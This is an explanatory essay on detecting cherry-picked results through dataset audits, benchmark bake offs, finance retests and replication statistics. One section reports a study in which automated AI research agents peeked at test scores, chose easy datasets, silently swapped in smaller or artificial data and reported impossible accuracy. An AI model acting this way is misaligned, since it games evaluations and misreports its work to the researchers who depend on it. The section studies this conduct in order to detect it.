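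Hung and Fithian (2019), in *Statistical Methods for Replicability Assessment*, demonstrate the same selection effect with repeated experiments. They simulate pairs of studies that measure the same true effect, and keep only the pairs in which the first study was significant. The second study in these pairs tends to find a smaller effect than the first. Hung and Fithian call this kind of selection the most innocuous explanation for disappointing repeats, and they develop tests that allow for it. An inspector could also allow for it by estimating how much an honestly reported result should be expected to drop on new data, given that it had to be good enough to publish.

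This correction matters most for small improvements, where power is low and significant results exaggerate most. *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink* (2020) explains that a stricter threshold can make the exaggeration worse because it lowers power further. Raising the minimum improvement has the same drawback. If the real improvement and the minimum are both 0.5, only 5% of honest reports will qualify, and the uncorrected test will flag about 40% of those that do.

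In these flagged cases, the published average is too high only because of luck, so a flag alone isn't evidence of misconduct by the developer.

### Making logistic regression beat boosted trees

Komiyama and Maehara also tried the test on real data. They collected 66 datasets for binary classification, in which an algorithm sorts cases into two groups, and compared two well-known methods, logistic regression and gradient-boosted trees. Logistic regression adds up the input variables with a weight for each. Gradient-boosted trees combine many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones.

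Each method's score runs from 0, which is no better than always guessing the more common group, to 1, which is perfect. Boosted trees scored higher than logistic regression on most of the datasets, and 0.13 higher on average. The reporter's task was to show that logistic regression was better.

Picking the five datasets that most favored logistic regression was enough to make it beat boosted trees with a p-value of about 0.0026. An inspector then drew five datasets at random from the 66 and compared the averages. The inspector detected the bias in 959 of 1,000 such draws. Komiyama and Maehara report similar results with five to ten published datasets.

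The 96% success rate is impressive for only five fresh datasets, but the example is favourable. Logistic regression was worse than its rival, so the inspector's average was usually well below zero and the difference was easier to see. A new algorithm that is no better than the old one, but also no worse, would be harder to catch. A p-value of 0.0026 from five datasets corresponds to an average of 1.25, and if the true average were zero, the inspector would catch the report only about 68% of the time.

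The 1,000 trials also differed only in which datasets the inspector drew. They all tested the same report about the same two methods, so they don't show how often the test would succeed across different algorithms. And the inspector drew from the same list the reporter had used, which is rarely possible with a real paper.

Komiyama and Maehara also rescaled the results to have a standard deviation of 1. A checker normally has to estimate the standard deviation from the results and use a t-test, which allows for the extra uncertainty. In Komiyama and Maehara's simulations, estimating it made false claims easier to make and harder to detect. They attribute the difficulty of detection mainly to the t-test, which needs a larger difference to reach significance when there are few datasets.

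The first problem arises because selected results are so similar to each other. The best ten of 30 have about half the true standard deviation, which makes the improvement look more consistent than it is. With a minimum of 0.5, 57% of the worthless reports in the example would pass if the standard deviation were known, and more than 80% would pass if it were estimated from the selected results. The underestimate also partly helps the inspector, because it makes the difference between the two averages look larger. But an inspector who wants a trustworthy standard deviation should estimate it from the randomly drawn datasets alone.

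### Testing the algorithm itself

The inspector's test measures only the difference between the published and fresh averages, so it can't be used to distinguish a good algorithm from a bad one. Suppose an algorithm has a real improvement of 1, and its developer publishes only the best ten of 30 results. The published average will be about 2.06, and an inspector with ten fresh datasets will flag the report about 80% of the time, the same rate as for a worthless algorithm. The flag is correct because the results were cherry-picked, but readers would be wrong to dismiss the algorithm because of it.

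To find out whether the algorithm works, the inspector can ignore the published results and apply the ordinary test to the results on the fresh datasets. Since the inspector drew those datasets at random, a worthless algorithm will pass only 5% of the time, whatever the reporter did. With ten fresh datasets, an algorithm with a real improvement of 1 will pass 94% of the time, compared with 43% under the full procedure. This test doesn't need a minimum improvement either.

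It therefore makes sense for an inspector to report the average on the fresh datasets first, then compare it with the published average to judge how much the paper exaggerated. The inspector still needs more data to detect small improvements, such as about 25 fresh datasets to detect a real improvement of 0.5 with 80% power.

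## Dataset audits in practice and the conditions they need

To audit a claim, an inspector needs a list of all the relevant datasets, a random sample from that list, a version of the method that runs, and rival methods tuned as carefully as the new one. The claim also has to be broad enough to cover the whole list. These conditions are hard to meet all at once. The closest thing to a dataset audit in machine learning so far is a large comparison in which researchers rerun many published methods on an entire collection of datasets.

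### How few datasets it takes

*The UCR Time Series Archive* (Dau, Bagnall and colleagues, 2018) includes a mock report written to show how misleading a partial comparison can be. The archive, kept at the University of California, Riverside, holds datasets for time-series classification, in which an algorithm sorts sequences of measurements, such as heartbeats, into classes. The mock report presents a new measure of how similar two sequences are, which beats a standard measure on all 20 datasets in its table. The numbers are real, but the "new" measure is the standard one applied after removing the first quarter of every sequence.

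The archive had 85 datasets before its 2018 expansion. The trick cut the error rate by at least one percentage point on only 19 of them, and the table included all 19. An inspector who drew 20 datasets at random would have found, on average, four or five gains of that size. On one dataset outside the table, the trick raised the error rate by 23 percentage points.

Roque, Soares and colleagues (2024), in *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting*, did something similar for forecasting methods. They ran 13 methods on 13 common datasets, then looked for the selection of datasets that made each method look best. With four datasets, a typical number for papers in this field, six of the methods could rank first and ten could rank in the top three. With three datasets, seven could rank first and 12 in the top three. Using six datasets instead of three cut the risk of identifying the wrong method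 as best by about 40%, but ten methods could still rank in the top three. One neural network, Informer, ranked anywhere from first to last depending on the dataset, but could still rank first overall on a well-chosen set of five.

These figures show what a determined author could do, but not how often authors do it. Some of the methods that could rank first also deserve that rank.

The 2026 meta-analysis *Bias in Filter Feature Selection Evaluation* found that feature selection papers reported their new method beating every rival on an average of 78% of datasets. That share fell from 100% in papers from before 2010 to 68.5% in papers from the 2020s, while the average number of datasets rose from 3.4 to 11. We would expect this if small selections of datasets were easier to cherry-pick.

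We would also expect this without any cherry-picking, because the average number of rivals rose from 2.6 to 7.7 over the same period and a method has to beat all of them to score a win. A method as good as its rivals would win on a quarter of datasets against three rivals and on a ninth against eight. The field also matured, so large improvements became harder to find. The numbers of datasets, rivals and new methods together explain 33% of the variation in win rates, but only 25 papers had a win rate to analyse, and three irrelevant variables would explain about 12% by chance. Although the study gives a reason to audit the field, it can't replace an audit because nobody reran any of the methods for it.

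### What belongs on the list

An audit that picks datasets at random still depends on the quality of the list it picks from. The standard list for time-series classification is the UCR archive, which now has 128 datasets. In *Fifty-Two Shades of Pig*, Swelam, Küken and colleagues (2026) traced all 128 to their sources and found that 52 don't pose a real prediction problem. Three of these come from an experiment on whether signals such as airway pressure could reveal bleeding in pigs before it became critical. In the archive, the task is instead to identify which of 52 pigs produced the recording. A method could pass an audit because it identifies individual pigs well, even though that wouldn't help a hospital detect bleeding.

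In 41 of the 128 datasets, the test data overlap with the training data in some way. The true number may be higher, because 65 datasets lack the information needed for a full check. In one dataset, 67 of the 180 test sequences are exact copies of training sequences, so a method can score well by memorising them. Only 38 of the 128 datasets contain measurements over time and pose a real task, and about a quarter of those have overlapping data.

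Another problem is that the inspector's test treats every dataset as independent, although the archive often splits one recording into several channels and counts each as a dataset. Suppose 12 of an inspector's 20 datasets come from four recordings, with three near-identical channels each. The average of all 20 is then only about as precise as one from nine independent datasets, so the test will raise false alarms more often than the stated 5% of the time. It would be better to draw recordings first and then one channel from each.

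Inspectors also have to draw the datasets at random, and they should draw only once. An inspector who dislikes a method can keep drawing until it fails. If an honest report covers ten random datasets and a hostile inspector makes 20 separate draws of ten, the report has about a one in three chance of failing at least one draw. Inspectors should therefore fix the drawing procedure in advance and publish every draw, for the same reasons that authors should preregister.

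### The time-series bake offs

Bagnall, Bostrom and colleagues (2016) carried out the first of the large comparisons that researchers in this field call "bake offs". In *The Great Time Series Classification Bake Off*, they rewrote 18 recently published algorithms in one programming framework and ran each on all 85 datasets then in the archive, with 100 random splits into training and test data. Only nine were significantly more accurate than both of two standard benchmarks.

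An algorithm could fail by beating one benchmark but not the other, even if its paper had only claimed to beat the first, so the failures don't mean that half of the papers were wrong. Bagnall and colleagues could reproduce the published results of three algorithms, which covered 20, 43 and 47 datasets. The bake off also tested the algorithms on the rest of the archive, which a rerun of the published experiments would not have done.

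An algorithm by Bagnall's own group, which had also contributed 40 of the 85 datasets, clearly won. The team called the outcome gratifying but a little embarrassing. They released all the code and results so that others could check them, but an evaluation by someone with no algorithm in the comparison would still be more convincing.

The bake off team considered only algorithms with available source code, and left out at least two good candidates that they couldn't implement. The results are therefore weak evidence about algorithms whose authors share nothing. Rewriting an algorithm is risky too, because a poor score may come from a mistake in the new version.

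Unequal treatment of competing algorithms is harder to spot. Most papers reported that one of the benchmark algorithms had an error rate of 17.9% on a dataset called Coffee, and new algorithms easily beat that rate. But those papers used data that had not been normalised (put on a common scale). With normalised data, the benchmark made no errors.

The inspector's test can't detect a badly set up rival, because the new method will look better by the same margin on the published datasets and the fresh ones. To detect the problem, the inspector has to set up the rivals again with the same care as the new method. *A Closer Look at Deep Learning Methods on Tabular Datasets* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2024) did this on a large scale, comparing 32 methods on 300 datasets and allowing 100 tuning trials for each method on each dataset.

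The first bake off is now ten years old, and newer algorithms have overtaken most of those it tested. Middlehurst, Schäfer and Bagnall (2023) ran a second one, *Bake off redux*, which compared newer algorithms on 112 datasets. They worried that long use of the archive had led developers to overfit their algorithms to it, so they tested the best ones on 30 more datasets. The same two algorithms ranked highest both times, and one of them was again by members of the team. This is fairly reassuring, though 15 of the 30 extra datasets were already in the archive in a less convenient format, and only 11 were completely new to it.

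Newer comparisons exist, but no independent one is on the same scale. In *The Multiverse of Time Series Machine Learning*, Middlehurst, Rushbrooke and colleagues (2026) expanded a sister archive of problems with several simultaneous measurements from 30 to 133 datasets. Researchers had used the old version as evidence for well over 100 published algorithms, many of them tested on only a narrow or specially chosen part of it. The team tested several established and recent algorithms on the new version, but regards the results as a starting point for a full bake off.

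The most recent run on the original archive, from July 2026, comes from the developers of a competing method. In *TimEE*, Küken, Hoo and colleagues (2026) used all 128 datasets and found that their method beat every existing pre-trained model they tested. Using the whole archive rules out cherry-picked datasets, but the developers still chose the rival methods, and their main list omits both winners from 2023. It also doesn't correct flaws in the archive itself, and four months later several of the same researchers published the study that found the 52 artificial tasks.

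### Honest specialists

Some methods are useful because they work well on one kind of data. In the comparison by Ye and colleagues, logistic regression was mediocre on average but was the most accurate method on 5.3% of the two-class datasets. Recommending it for data of that kind is good advice, even though it would do badly in a general audit.

The inspector's test can mistake a developer who openly limits a claim to certain datasets for a cherry-picker. Suppose a method has a real improvement of 1.5 (in the standard-deviation units used earlier) on a tenth of all datasets and makes no difference on the rest. Its developer says where it works and tests it on ten random datasets from that tenth. If the inspector draws ten datasets from the full list, the test will flag the report about 90% of the time. If the inspector draws only from the tenth that the claim covers, the rate falls to about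 5%.

So the inspector should draw from the datasets the paper makes a claim about. Authors can cheat by finding the datasets where a method wins and then inventing a description that fits them. For example, they could present throwing away the first quarter of each sequence as a method "for recordings with uninformative openings". To prevent this, the description should depend on features that anyone can check without running the method, and it should cover plenty of datasets that the authors didn't use. Dau and colleagues praise a paper that tested a slow algorithm on 17 datasets chosen because they had relatively few cases. An inspector could apply the same rule to the rest of the archive.

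If a description is so narrow that no other datasets fit it, nobody can audit the claim. Readers should then treat the claim as applying only to the datasets the paper used.

### Whether a small subset is enough

Running every method on every dataset takes a lot of computation, so several teams have looked for smaller collections that give the same results. In *Benchmarking on Tasks That Matter*, Gusev and Zaytsev (2026) used existing results for 35 classification methods on 112 time-series datasets to check how well the ranking of methods on a small subset matched the ranking on all 112. They measured the match with a rank correlation, which is 1 if the two orders are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated.

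Random subsets did surprisingly well, with an average correlation with the full ranking of about 0.92 across sizes from two to 20 datasets. The best selection strategy, which repeatedly adds the dataset least like those already chosen, reached 0.95 with only five datasets. It compares datasets by features of the data, not by any method's results. The gains were similar for language tasks. For recommender systems, which suggest products or films, random subsets averaged about 0.83 and no strategy improved on that.

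A correlation of 0.92 is less useful for an audit than it sounds, because much of it comes from easy comparisons, such as those between strong recent methods and weak old ones. A new paper usually claims a small improvement over the best rival. Gusev and Zaytsev also report mean reciprocal rank, a score that normally equals 1 when the subset ranks the true winner first, a half when it ranks it second, and so on. For time series, random subsets averaged about 0.63, and the strategy with the best overall correlation did no better. A subset can therefore rank methods in roughly the right order and still often rank the wrong one first.

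Ye and colleagues offer a subset of 45 of their 300 datasets on which the methods rank much as they do on the full collection. But they chose it after running all the methods on all 300, so its ranking of those methods was bound to agree with the full one, and might not for a new kind of method.

Developers can also tune their methods to any fixed subset once it is public. The inspector's test relies on the fresh datasets being a random sample, and a set chosen to be dissimilar is not random. It seems best to develop a method on a chosen subset and audit it on a fresh random sample, which can be small only if the claimed improvement is large.

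### Why three finance retests disagreed

Finance researchers have had a similar argument about selection. They have published hundreds of "return predictors", features of a company that seem to forecast the return on its shares, such as a low share price relative to its assets. They usually test a predictor by checking whether buying the shares that score highest on it and selling those that score lowest would have earned an average profit significantly above zero.

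Three teams separately retested these predictors as a group. *Replicating Anomalies* (Hou, Xue and Zhang, 2020) found that most failed. *Open Source Cross-Sectional Asset Pricing* (Chen and Zimmermann, 2022) found that nearly all succeeded, and *Is There a Replication Crisis in Finance?* (Jensen, Kelly and Pedersen, 2023) found that most held up.

| Team | Predictors | Share that held up |
|---|---|---|
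| Hou, Xue and Zhang | 452 | 35%, or 18% with a stricter threshold for multiple tests |
| Chen and Zimmermann | 161 that were clearly significant in the original papers | 98% |
| Jensen, Kelly and Pedersen | 153 | About 82% |

Much of the disagreement comes from how the teams treated very small companies. These make up about 60% of listed US companies but only about 3% of the market's value. Many original papers gave every company equal weight, so tiny companies dominated the result. Many of the profits disappeared when Hou, Xue and Zhang weighted companies by market value, but Chen and Zimmermann reproduced them by following each original paper's method.

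The lists also differed. Hou, Xue and Zhang counted the same feature several times if investors could hold the shares for different periods, and they included features that the original papers had not clearly shown to predict returns. Chen and Zimmermann separated out the features with weak original evidence. A feature that was not significant in the original paper has not failed a check if it is also not significant when retested.

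Jensen, Kelly and Pedersen limited the weight of the largest companies and measured the profit left after adjusting for market-wide movements. Their statistical model also pools evidence, so a predictor gains support when similar ones do well. Pooling is sensible if related predictors share a cause, but it can lend support to a weak predictor.

Chen and Zimmermann did something close to a reproduction. Their 98% is good evidence that the original calculations were sound but, as with any reproduction, it isn't evidence against selection. Hou, Xue and Zhang's re-analysis showed that many predictors depend on companies too small to matter much to large investors. Only Jensen, Kelly and Pedersen went well beyond the original data, by testing the predictors in 93 countries. Most worked there too, which is the best evidence of the three that the predictors are not just the product of a search through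 US data.

### Auditing AI systems through their logs

AI systems that carry out whole research projects can make the same kinds of selection, but they can also record it. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested two such systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, on an invented task that neither could have seen.

In one experiment, each system had to choose the best of five candidate studies from the same project. The candidates ranked in the same order on the training data, the validation data used to make choices, and the test data, which researchers are supposed to set aside until the end. Luo and colleagues then reversed only the test scores. A system that chose properly would have made the same choices. Instead, The AI Scientist v2 picked the candidate with the worst training and validation scores 49% of the time, up from 0%. For Agent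 Laboratory, the figure rose from 1% to 10%.

The systems also chose datasets badly. Agent Laboratory had to pick four from a randomly ordered list of 20, and in 82% of its selections it took the first four. The AI Scientist v2 took 47% of its picks from the easiest group when it was given the best previous scores, compared with 18% when it wasn't. Both systems sometimes replaced the supplied data with a smaller or artificial set, and the finished papers didn't always disclose this. In two runs, The AI Scientist v2 reported 100% accuracy on a test where a fifth of the labels were deliberately wrong, which should have limited accuracy to about 80%.

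Luo and colleagues tested whether a reviewer could notice such problems by having another AI model judge 200 projects for each of four flaws. Half of the projects had the flaw. The model was right 51% of the time when it had only the paper, which is no better than guessing, and 74% of the time when it also had the code and the full log of trials.

| Flaw | Paper only: caught / false alarms | With log and code: caught / false alarms |
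|---|---|---|
| Picking the best test result | 32% / 25% | 67% / 27% |
| Unsuitable choice of datasets | 67% / 52% | 87% / 42% |
| All four flaws | 47% / 44% | 78% / 30% |

False alarms would be a serious problem in practice. If researchers picked the best test result in one project in ten, then among 100 projects the model would catch about seven of those ten and wrongly flag about 24 of the other 90. More than three quarters of its flags would be false. A person should therefore check the log of each flagged project to see which trials the paper left out. The systems and the reviewing model all date from 2025, so newer ones may do better. The researchers also inserted some of the flaws themselves by editing the code and logs, and real flaws may be easier or harder to find.

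Replaying an AI analyst estimates what it would have done with different data, while a log records what it did with the data it had. A complete log also shows how many datasets the developer tried, which is the number required to calculate the conservative p-value. A reader could use it to correct for the selection without running anything, as long as the developer had not tried other datasets elsewhere first.

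## Repeating a study with new data and judging the result

Outside machine learning, researchers seldom have a list of ready-made datasets to draw from, so replicating a study often means recruiting new participants or running a new experiment. That takes longer than checking the original data, but the hard part is often deciding whether the original claim still holds.

### Planning the study

The checker first chooses which claim to test, preferably a single result that the paper presents as its main evidence. A paper may report dozens of results, and a checker who does not choose in advance can later point to whichever one failed.

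The checker next chooses which data to use. Collecting new data gives control over the sample and the measurements. For a claim about voters or companies, it is often cheaper to use existing data that the authors didn't analyse, such as a later wave of the same survey. But the checker then can't enlarge the sample, and may already have some idea of what the data show.

The most faithful test of a finding sometimes requires changing the original procedure. FORRT's *Execution of Replications*, a handbook chapter on replication methods, mentions an experiment published in 2000 in which participants valued a ten-year-old Opel in German marks. Anyone repeating it today needs a different car and currency. The checker has to work out which features of the original matter to the claim, keep those, and report every change. Asking the original authors for their materials and for comments on the plan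 helps, though they may still reject the result.

Before collecting any data, the checker also states which results would count as success and which as failure. FORRT considers this the most important part of a replication's preregistration. The rule can have stages. For example, a replication of an experiment on fear might first require evidence that the film frightened people, and count as inconclusive without it. A Registered Report suits replications well because, as *Concerns About Replicability Across Two Crises in Social Psychology* points out, it stops reviewers from criticising the design once they have seen the results.

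### How large the sample must be

A repeat study usually needs more participants than the original had. Suppose the original result only just reached significance (p = 0.05, or a z-statistic of 1.96) and its estimate is exactly right. The z-statistic of a same-sized repeat is then equally likely to land above or below 1.96, so the repeat has 50% power. If the true effect is half as large, the repeat's z-statistic will vary around 0.98 and exceed 1.96 only 16% of the time.

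For 90% power, the z-statistic has to average 3.24, because it falls more than 1.28 below its average only 10% of the time. That average grows with the square root of the sample size. The required sample, as a multiple of the original one, is therefore:

(3.24 ÷ (original z-statistic × true effect as a share of the published one))²

If the original z-statistic was 1.96 and the true effect is half the size reported, a replication needs about 11 times as many participants as the original, or (3.24 ÷ 0.98)². This gives it a 90% chance of detecting the effect at the two-sided 5% significance level. An original study with 200 participants would need a replication with about 2,200.

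| Original p-value | Power of a same-sized repeat: published effect / half of it | Sample for 90% power: published effect / half of it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 50% / 16% | 2.7 times / 11 times |
| 0.01 | 73% / 25% | 1.6 times / 6.3 times |
| 0.001 | 91% / 38% | 1.0 times / 3.9 times |

Researchers repeating a study commonly choose a sample that would give about 90% power if the published estimate were right. If the original result had p = 0.05, they need a sample 2.7 times as large as the original. The power of that sample falls to 37% if the true effect is half the published estimate.

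Vu (2023), in *Why Are Replication Rates So Low?*, proves that choosing sample sizes to give 90% power at the original estimate would produce lower average power, even if published estimates were right on average. An overestimate leads the replicators to recruit too few people, which loses more power than an equally large underestimate gains. Suppose the true effect is 1 and two original studies estimate it at 0.7 and 1.3. The replications would have nearly 100% power after the low estimate and 70% after the high one, an average of 85%. The shortfall is larger when the original studies had low power. Vu calculates that a study with 33% power has about a 50% chance of replicating, even without p-hacking or publication bias.

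In the "small telescopes" approach, the checker works out how large an effect would have to be for the original study to have a 33% chance of detecting it. This depends on the study's sample size, not its published estimate. The checker then tests whether the true effect is smaller than that. If it is, the original study was too small to provide good evidence for its claim, like a telescope too small to show the object its user reported. The test needs 2.5 times the original sample for 80% power, but FORRT recommends 4.5 times, for 95%.

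In FORRT's example, three studies with 793 participants had found an average correlation of −0.11, and the margin of error reached almost to zero. A replication would need 108,218 participants to rule out even the weakest effect within that margin, but the small telescopes test would require only 3,569.

### What happened to 164 papers

*Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the largest sets of replications so far. The work was part of SCORE, the US programme that also produced the reproductions by Miske and colleagues and the re-analyses by Aczel and colleagues.

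The organisers started with a stratified random sample of 3,900 papers published in 62 journals from 2009 to 2018, and made 1,500 of them eligible for replication. They then matched papers with research teams with the skills and resources to repeat them. The teams began work on 198 papers and finished 164, covering 274 claims. These 164 are not a random sample. Psychology makes up 35% of them, compared with 24% of the original 3,900, and studies that were expensive to repeat probably dropped out. Nobody knows whether those studies would have replicated more or less often.

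The main test was whether the replication gave a significant result with the same pattern as the original. By this measure, 49.3% of the papers replicated, with a margin of error from 43.8% to 54.7%. Another 40.4% gave no significant result, and 9.7% gave a significant result with the opposite pattern. A paper with several claims could count as a partial success. If every claim is counted separately, 55.1% replicated.

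That last figure is surprisingly high. If none of the effects existed, chance would produce a significant result in the wrong direction only 2.5% of the time, or in about four of the 164 papers instead of 16. Some effects may really reverse in other settings, or the two studies may have measured different things. Chance could also play a larger part in claims about patterns more complicated than direction.

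The median correlation fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one measure that is associated with the other, so the typical share fell from about 6% to 1%. Effects were smaller in the replications for 80% of the papers with comparable figures.

The replications had a median sample of 545, compared with 206 in the original studies, and a median power of 99.6% to detect the published effect. They had much less power to detect effects as small as the ones they found. By the standard formula, a sample of 545 has about 65% power to detect a correlation of 0.10.

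Replications succeeded for 47.8% of the 98 papers tested with newly collected data and 51.4% of the other 66, which were tested with existing data. Effect sizes fell from 0.28 in the original studies to 0.11 in the replications with new data, and only from 0.13 to 0.10 in those with existing data, though some of the replications with existing data had low power. Success rates by field ranged from 42.5% in economics (24 papers) to 63.1% in education (13 papers), but with so few papers, chance could easily explain the difference.

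Replication Index, a blog about replication statistics, describes two possible explanations for a success rate near 50%. Most of the original effects may exist but be smaller than published, so that many replications missed them, or many of the original findings may be false. The overall rate can't show which explanation is right. If every true correlation were 0.10, about 65% of replications with 545 participants would succeed. If half of the effects were as large as published and the rest didn't exist, about 51% would.

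More recent papers may replicate more often. Clearer Thinking's *Three Surprises From Attempting To Replicate Recent Studies in Top Psychology Journals* describes 12 replications of randomly chosen studies, 10 of which completely or mostly succeeded. Psychologists in a survey had predicted a success rate of 55%. With so few studies, the true rate could be anywhere from about 52% to 98%. However, Villaseñor and Nax (2026), in *A meta-perspective on reproducibility and replication rates*, compared 31 replication projects and found no overall improvement over time.

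### How much of the fall selection predicts

Some of the fall from 0.25 to 0.10 would have happened even if every original effect were real and every replication perfect. Tyner and colleagues repeated only positive results, which tend to overestimate effects, so a replication's estimate is usually lower. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

If a repeat has the same sample size as a significant original and measures the same true effect, the probability that its estimate is larger than the original's is half the power. To be larger, the repeat's estimate must also be significant, which happens with a probability equal to the power. When both are significant, either is equally likely to be larger. With 50% power, 75% of repeats will therefore give a smaller estimate than the original, and with 34% power, 83% will.

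The Reproducibility Project: Psychology, published in 2015, repeated 100 studies from 2008. The effect was smaller the second time in 83% of cases, and only 36% of the replications gave a significant result in the original direction. Hung and Fithian show that selection for significant results could by itself produce these figures, which newspapers treated as signs of a crisis. In one of their examples, the true effect equals one standard error, which gives each study about 17% power. Only about 1% of the significant original results point in the wrong direction, yet more than four in five exact repeats fail.

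They then re-analysed the project's data, adjusting for the fact that original results had to be significant to be included. An original estimate just past the threshold could easily be significant by luck, so even a much smaller second estimate may be compatible with it. Of the 46 pairs suitable for this test, 18 (39%) differed significantly before the adjustment and 7 (15%) after it. With perfect repeats, about 5% would differ significantly.

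Hung and Fithian estimate that at least 35% of the true effects were smaller in the replications, and that 22% fell by a quarter or more. These figures are very uncertain, and the data can't rule out that all of the effects shrank.

They also estimated how many of the original claims got the direction wrong or concerned a negligible effect. When an effect doesn't exist, its significant p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 0.05, so half should be above 0.025. Among 68 suitable results, 11 were above 0.025, which suggests that about 22 of the claims (32%) were false, half of the 64% that readers might infer from the failed replications. A similar estimate from the replication data was higher, at 47%, and p-hacking in the original studies can't distort those data.

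Hung and Fithian's analysis is older than Tyner's project, but we can roughly estimate how much selection for significant results explains there too. Suppose the true correlation is 0.10 and the original study has 206 participants. The estimate must be at least about 0.14 to be significant, and the median significant estimate will be about 0.17. Selection would then explain roughly half of the gap between 0.10 and 0.25. It would explain more in smaller studies, so the remaining gap is only weak evidence of p-hacking or changed conditions.

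Vu used a model to predict the outcomes of three earlier projects from the original studies alone. The model allows for selective publication and for the way checkers choose their sample sizes, but assumes no p-hacking and no change in the true effects.

| Project | Replicated: predicted / observed | Replication effect as a share of the original: predicted / observed |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental economics | 60% / 61% | 0.70 / 0.66 |
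| Experimental social science | 54% / 57% | 0.53 / 0.44 |
| Psychology | 55% / 35% | 0.64 / 0.37 |

The model leaves little unexplained in economics but a good deal in psychology. The psychology row uses the same project that Hung and Fithian re-analysed. They tested each pair of studies separately, which makes a moderate shortfall hard to detect, whereas Vu looked at the total.

### Thirteen ways to judge success

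Tyner and colleagues judged their replications by 13 criteria, and the success rate ranged from 28.6% to 74.8% depending on the criterion. The median correlation was 0.25 in the original studies and 0.10 in the replications, with median sample sizes of 206 and 545 people.

| Criterion | The replication succeeds if | Imaginary pair | Papers that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-analysis | Pooling both studies gives a significant effect | Succeeds | 75% |
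| Small telescopes | Its effect isn't significantly below the one that the original had 33% power to detect | Succeeds | 69% |
| Prediction interval | Its estimate is close enough to the original, allowing for chance error in both | Barely succeeds | 51% |
| Significance | Its result is significant with the same pattern | Succeeds (p = 0.02) | 49% |
| Original's confidence interval | Its estimate is within the original's margin of error (0.12 to 0.37) | Fails | 39% |
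| Replication's confidence interval | The original estimate is within the replication's margin of error (0.02 to 0.18) | Fails | 29% |

If the replication had found 0.08 instead of 0.10, it would also have failed on significance and the prediction interval.

Each criterion has a weakness. Meta-analysis reuses the original result, which was selected for being positive, so it isn't an independent test. A replication can pass the small telescopes test merely because it is too small to show anything. If the original study was imprecise, the prediction interval is very wide and may include a replication that finds no effect at all. The replication's own confidence interval can be too narrow, because it shrinks as the sample grows. A very large replication will therefore exclude almost every original estimate, including one that was only slightly off. A replication can also fail this criterion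 by finding a larger effect than the original.

Lakens (2026), in *There are 13 ways to analyse a replication study*, objects to taking a median across criteria that answer different questions. He would keep two criteria. The first is whether the original significance test gives the same answer on new data, because the original authors made their claim by passing that test. The second is how the new effect size compares with the published one, because researchers also treat the published size as part of the claim. A related paper by Lakens and others, whose abstract appears on PREreview, recommends equivalence tests for comparing the sizes. The checker decides how large a difference would matter and then tests whether the actual difference is smaller.

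For the imaginary pair, the results would still support the claim that some positive correlation exists. The comparison of sizes would be inconclusive, because the gap between 0.25 and 0.10 isn't quite significant (p = 0.06) but is far too wide to show that the two correlations are equivalent.

*Replicability* (2025) rejects tests against zero altogether and calls the bare claim that an effect isn't zero "scientifically void". It argues that researchers should show an effect exceeds a threshold of relevance. This seems a better test when a field can agree on the threshold. If correlations below 0.05 were too small to matter, the imaginary replication would be inconclusive, because its margin of error runs from 0.02 to 0.18.

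Checkers who choose their criterion after seeing the results can also get the answer they prefer. Villaseñor and Nax found signs that replication projects may be more likely to report success rates based on confidence intervals when those rates are extreme. The evidence is only a pattern in a plot of 31 projects, but it suggests that selective reporting may affect replications as well as original studies.

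### Why one replication may not settle the matter

López-Nicolás and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of replication success*, tested criteria for judging whether a replication had succeeded, using simulated pairs of studies modelled on the SCORE data. At typical sample sizes, the criteria were unreliable. One original study and one replication often don't contain enough information to judge success.

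In the imaginary study, if the true correlation were 0.25, a replication with 545 people would almost certainly be significant, so a failure is strong evidence against an effect of the published size. But if the true correlation were 0.10, the replication would still fail 35% of the time, compared with 97.5% if there were no effect. Someone who began by thinking a correlation of 0.10 and no effect were equally likely should still give the small effect a 27% chance after a failure. A replication would need about 1,050 people to have 90% power to detect a correlation of 0.10, and about 4,200 for one of 0.05.

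López-Nicolás and colleagues also estimated effect sizes by combining each original study with its replication, using methods that correct the original for bias. The combined estimates were much closer to the replication's result than to the original's. Depending on the method, 59.2% to 81.3% of the pairs gave significant evidence of an effect, compared with the 49.3% of papers that replicated. This fits the idea that some replications missed small but real effects. However, the combined estimates still rely partly on the original data, and the correction may not remove every kind of bias.

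### When the checker gets it wrong

A replication can also fail because it was itself flawed. In one of the two failures it reported, Clearer Thinking concluded that its own replication had too little statistical power, so it doesn't count that result against the original paper.

Sometimes a replication changes the setting so much that it can't test the claim. Bryan, Yeager and O’Brien (2019), in *Replicator degrees of freedom allow publication of misleading failures to replicate*, cite an experiment that compared letters asking for charitable donations. In the original, 11.8% of recipients gave money. The replication used a mass email, and fewer than 0.002% did. Because almost nobody gave, the replication couldn't have shown which version worked better.

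Their main example is Bryan's own research. In 2011, Bryan and others reported that people were more likely to vote after answering survey questions about "being a voter" than after questions about "voting". A team led by Gerber repeated the study with more than 14 times as many people and found no effect. But that team surveyed people by telephone up to four days before mostly uncompetitive primary elections, whereas the original study took place just before two high-profile elections. Gerber's team ran a second replication before more prominent elections and again reported no effect.

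Bryan and colleagues re-analysed the data from that second replication. Gerber's team had adjusted for 95 variables, many of them closely related, which can make an estimate depend on a few participants. Bryan's team ran 270 models that it considered reasonable, and 137 of them (51%) showed a significant increase in turnout. To see how often this would happen by chance, the team shuffled the two wordings among the participants 10,000 times. Only 3.1% of the shuffled datasets produced as many significant models.

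This is good evidence that a checker's choices can determine the result, but weaker evidence that the wording works. Bryan and colleagues acknowledge that they aren't impartial. They used one-sided tests, which make significance easier to reach, and in the 270 models they left out everyone surveyed on election day, since many of those people had probably voted already. This exclusion is sensible, but they chose it after Gerber's team had published its results. When they added models with that team's choices, including election-day data, 42% of 1,200 models still gave a significant result.

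Preregistration doesn't fully prevent bias in a replication. Overturning a famous finding attracts more attention than confirming it, so a researcher repeating the study may have a reason to want the replication to fail. The researcher can preregister choices that make a significant result less likely, such as an unusually strict threshold or a long list of adjustments, and the plan will still look rigorous.

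The best safeguard is to have other people review the protocol before anyone knows the result. In Tyner's project, an independent editor and reviewers assessed each design and analysis plan, and at least one original author joined the review if willing. A reviewer who sees 95 adjustment variables in a plan can object while there is still time to change it.

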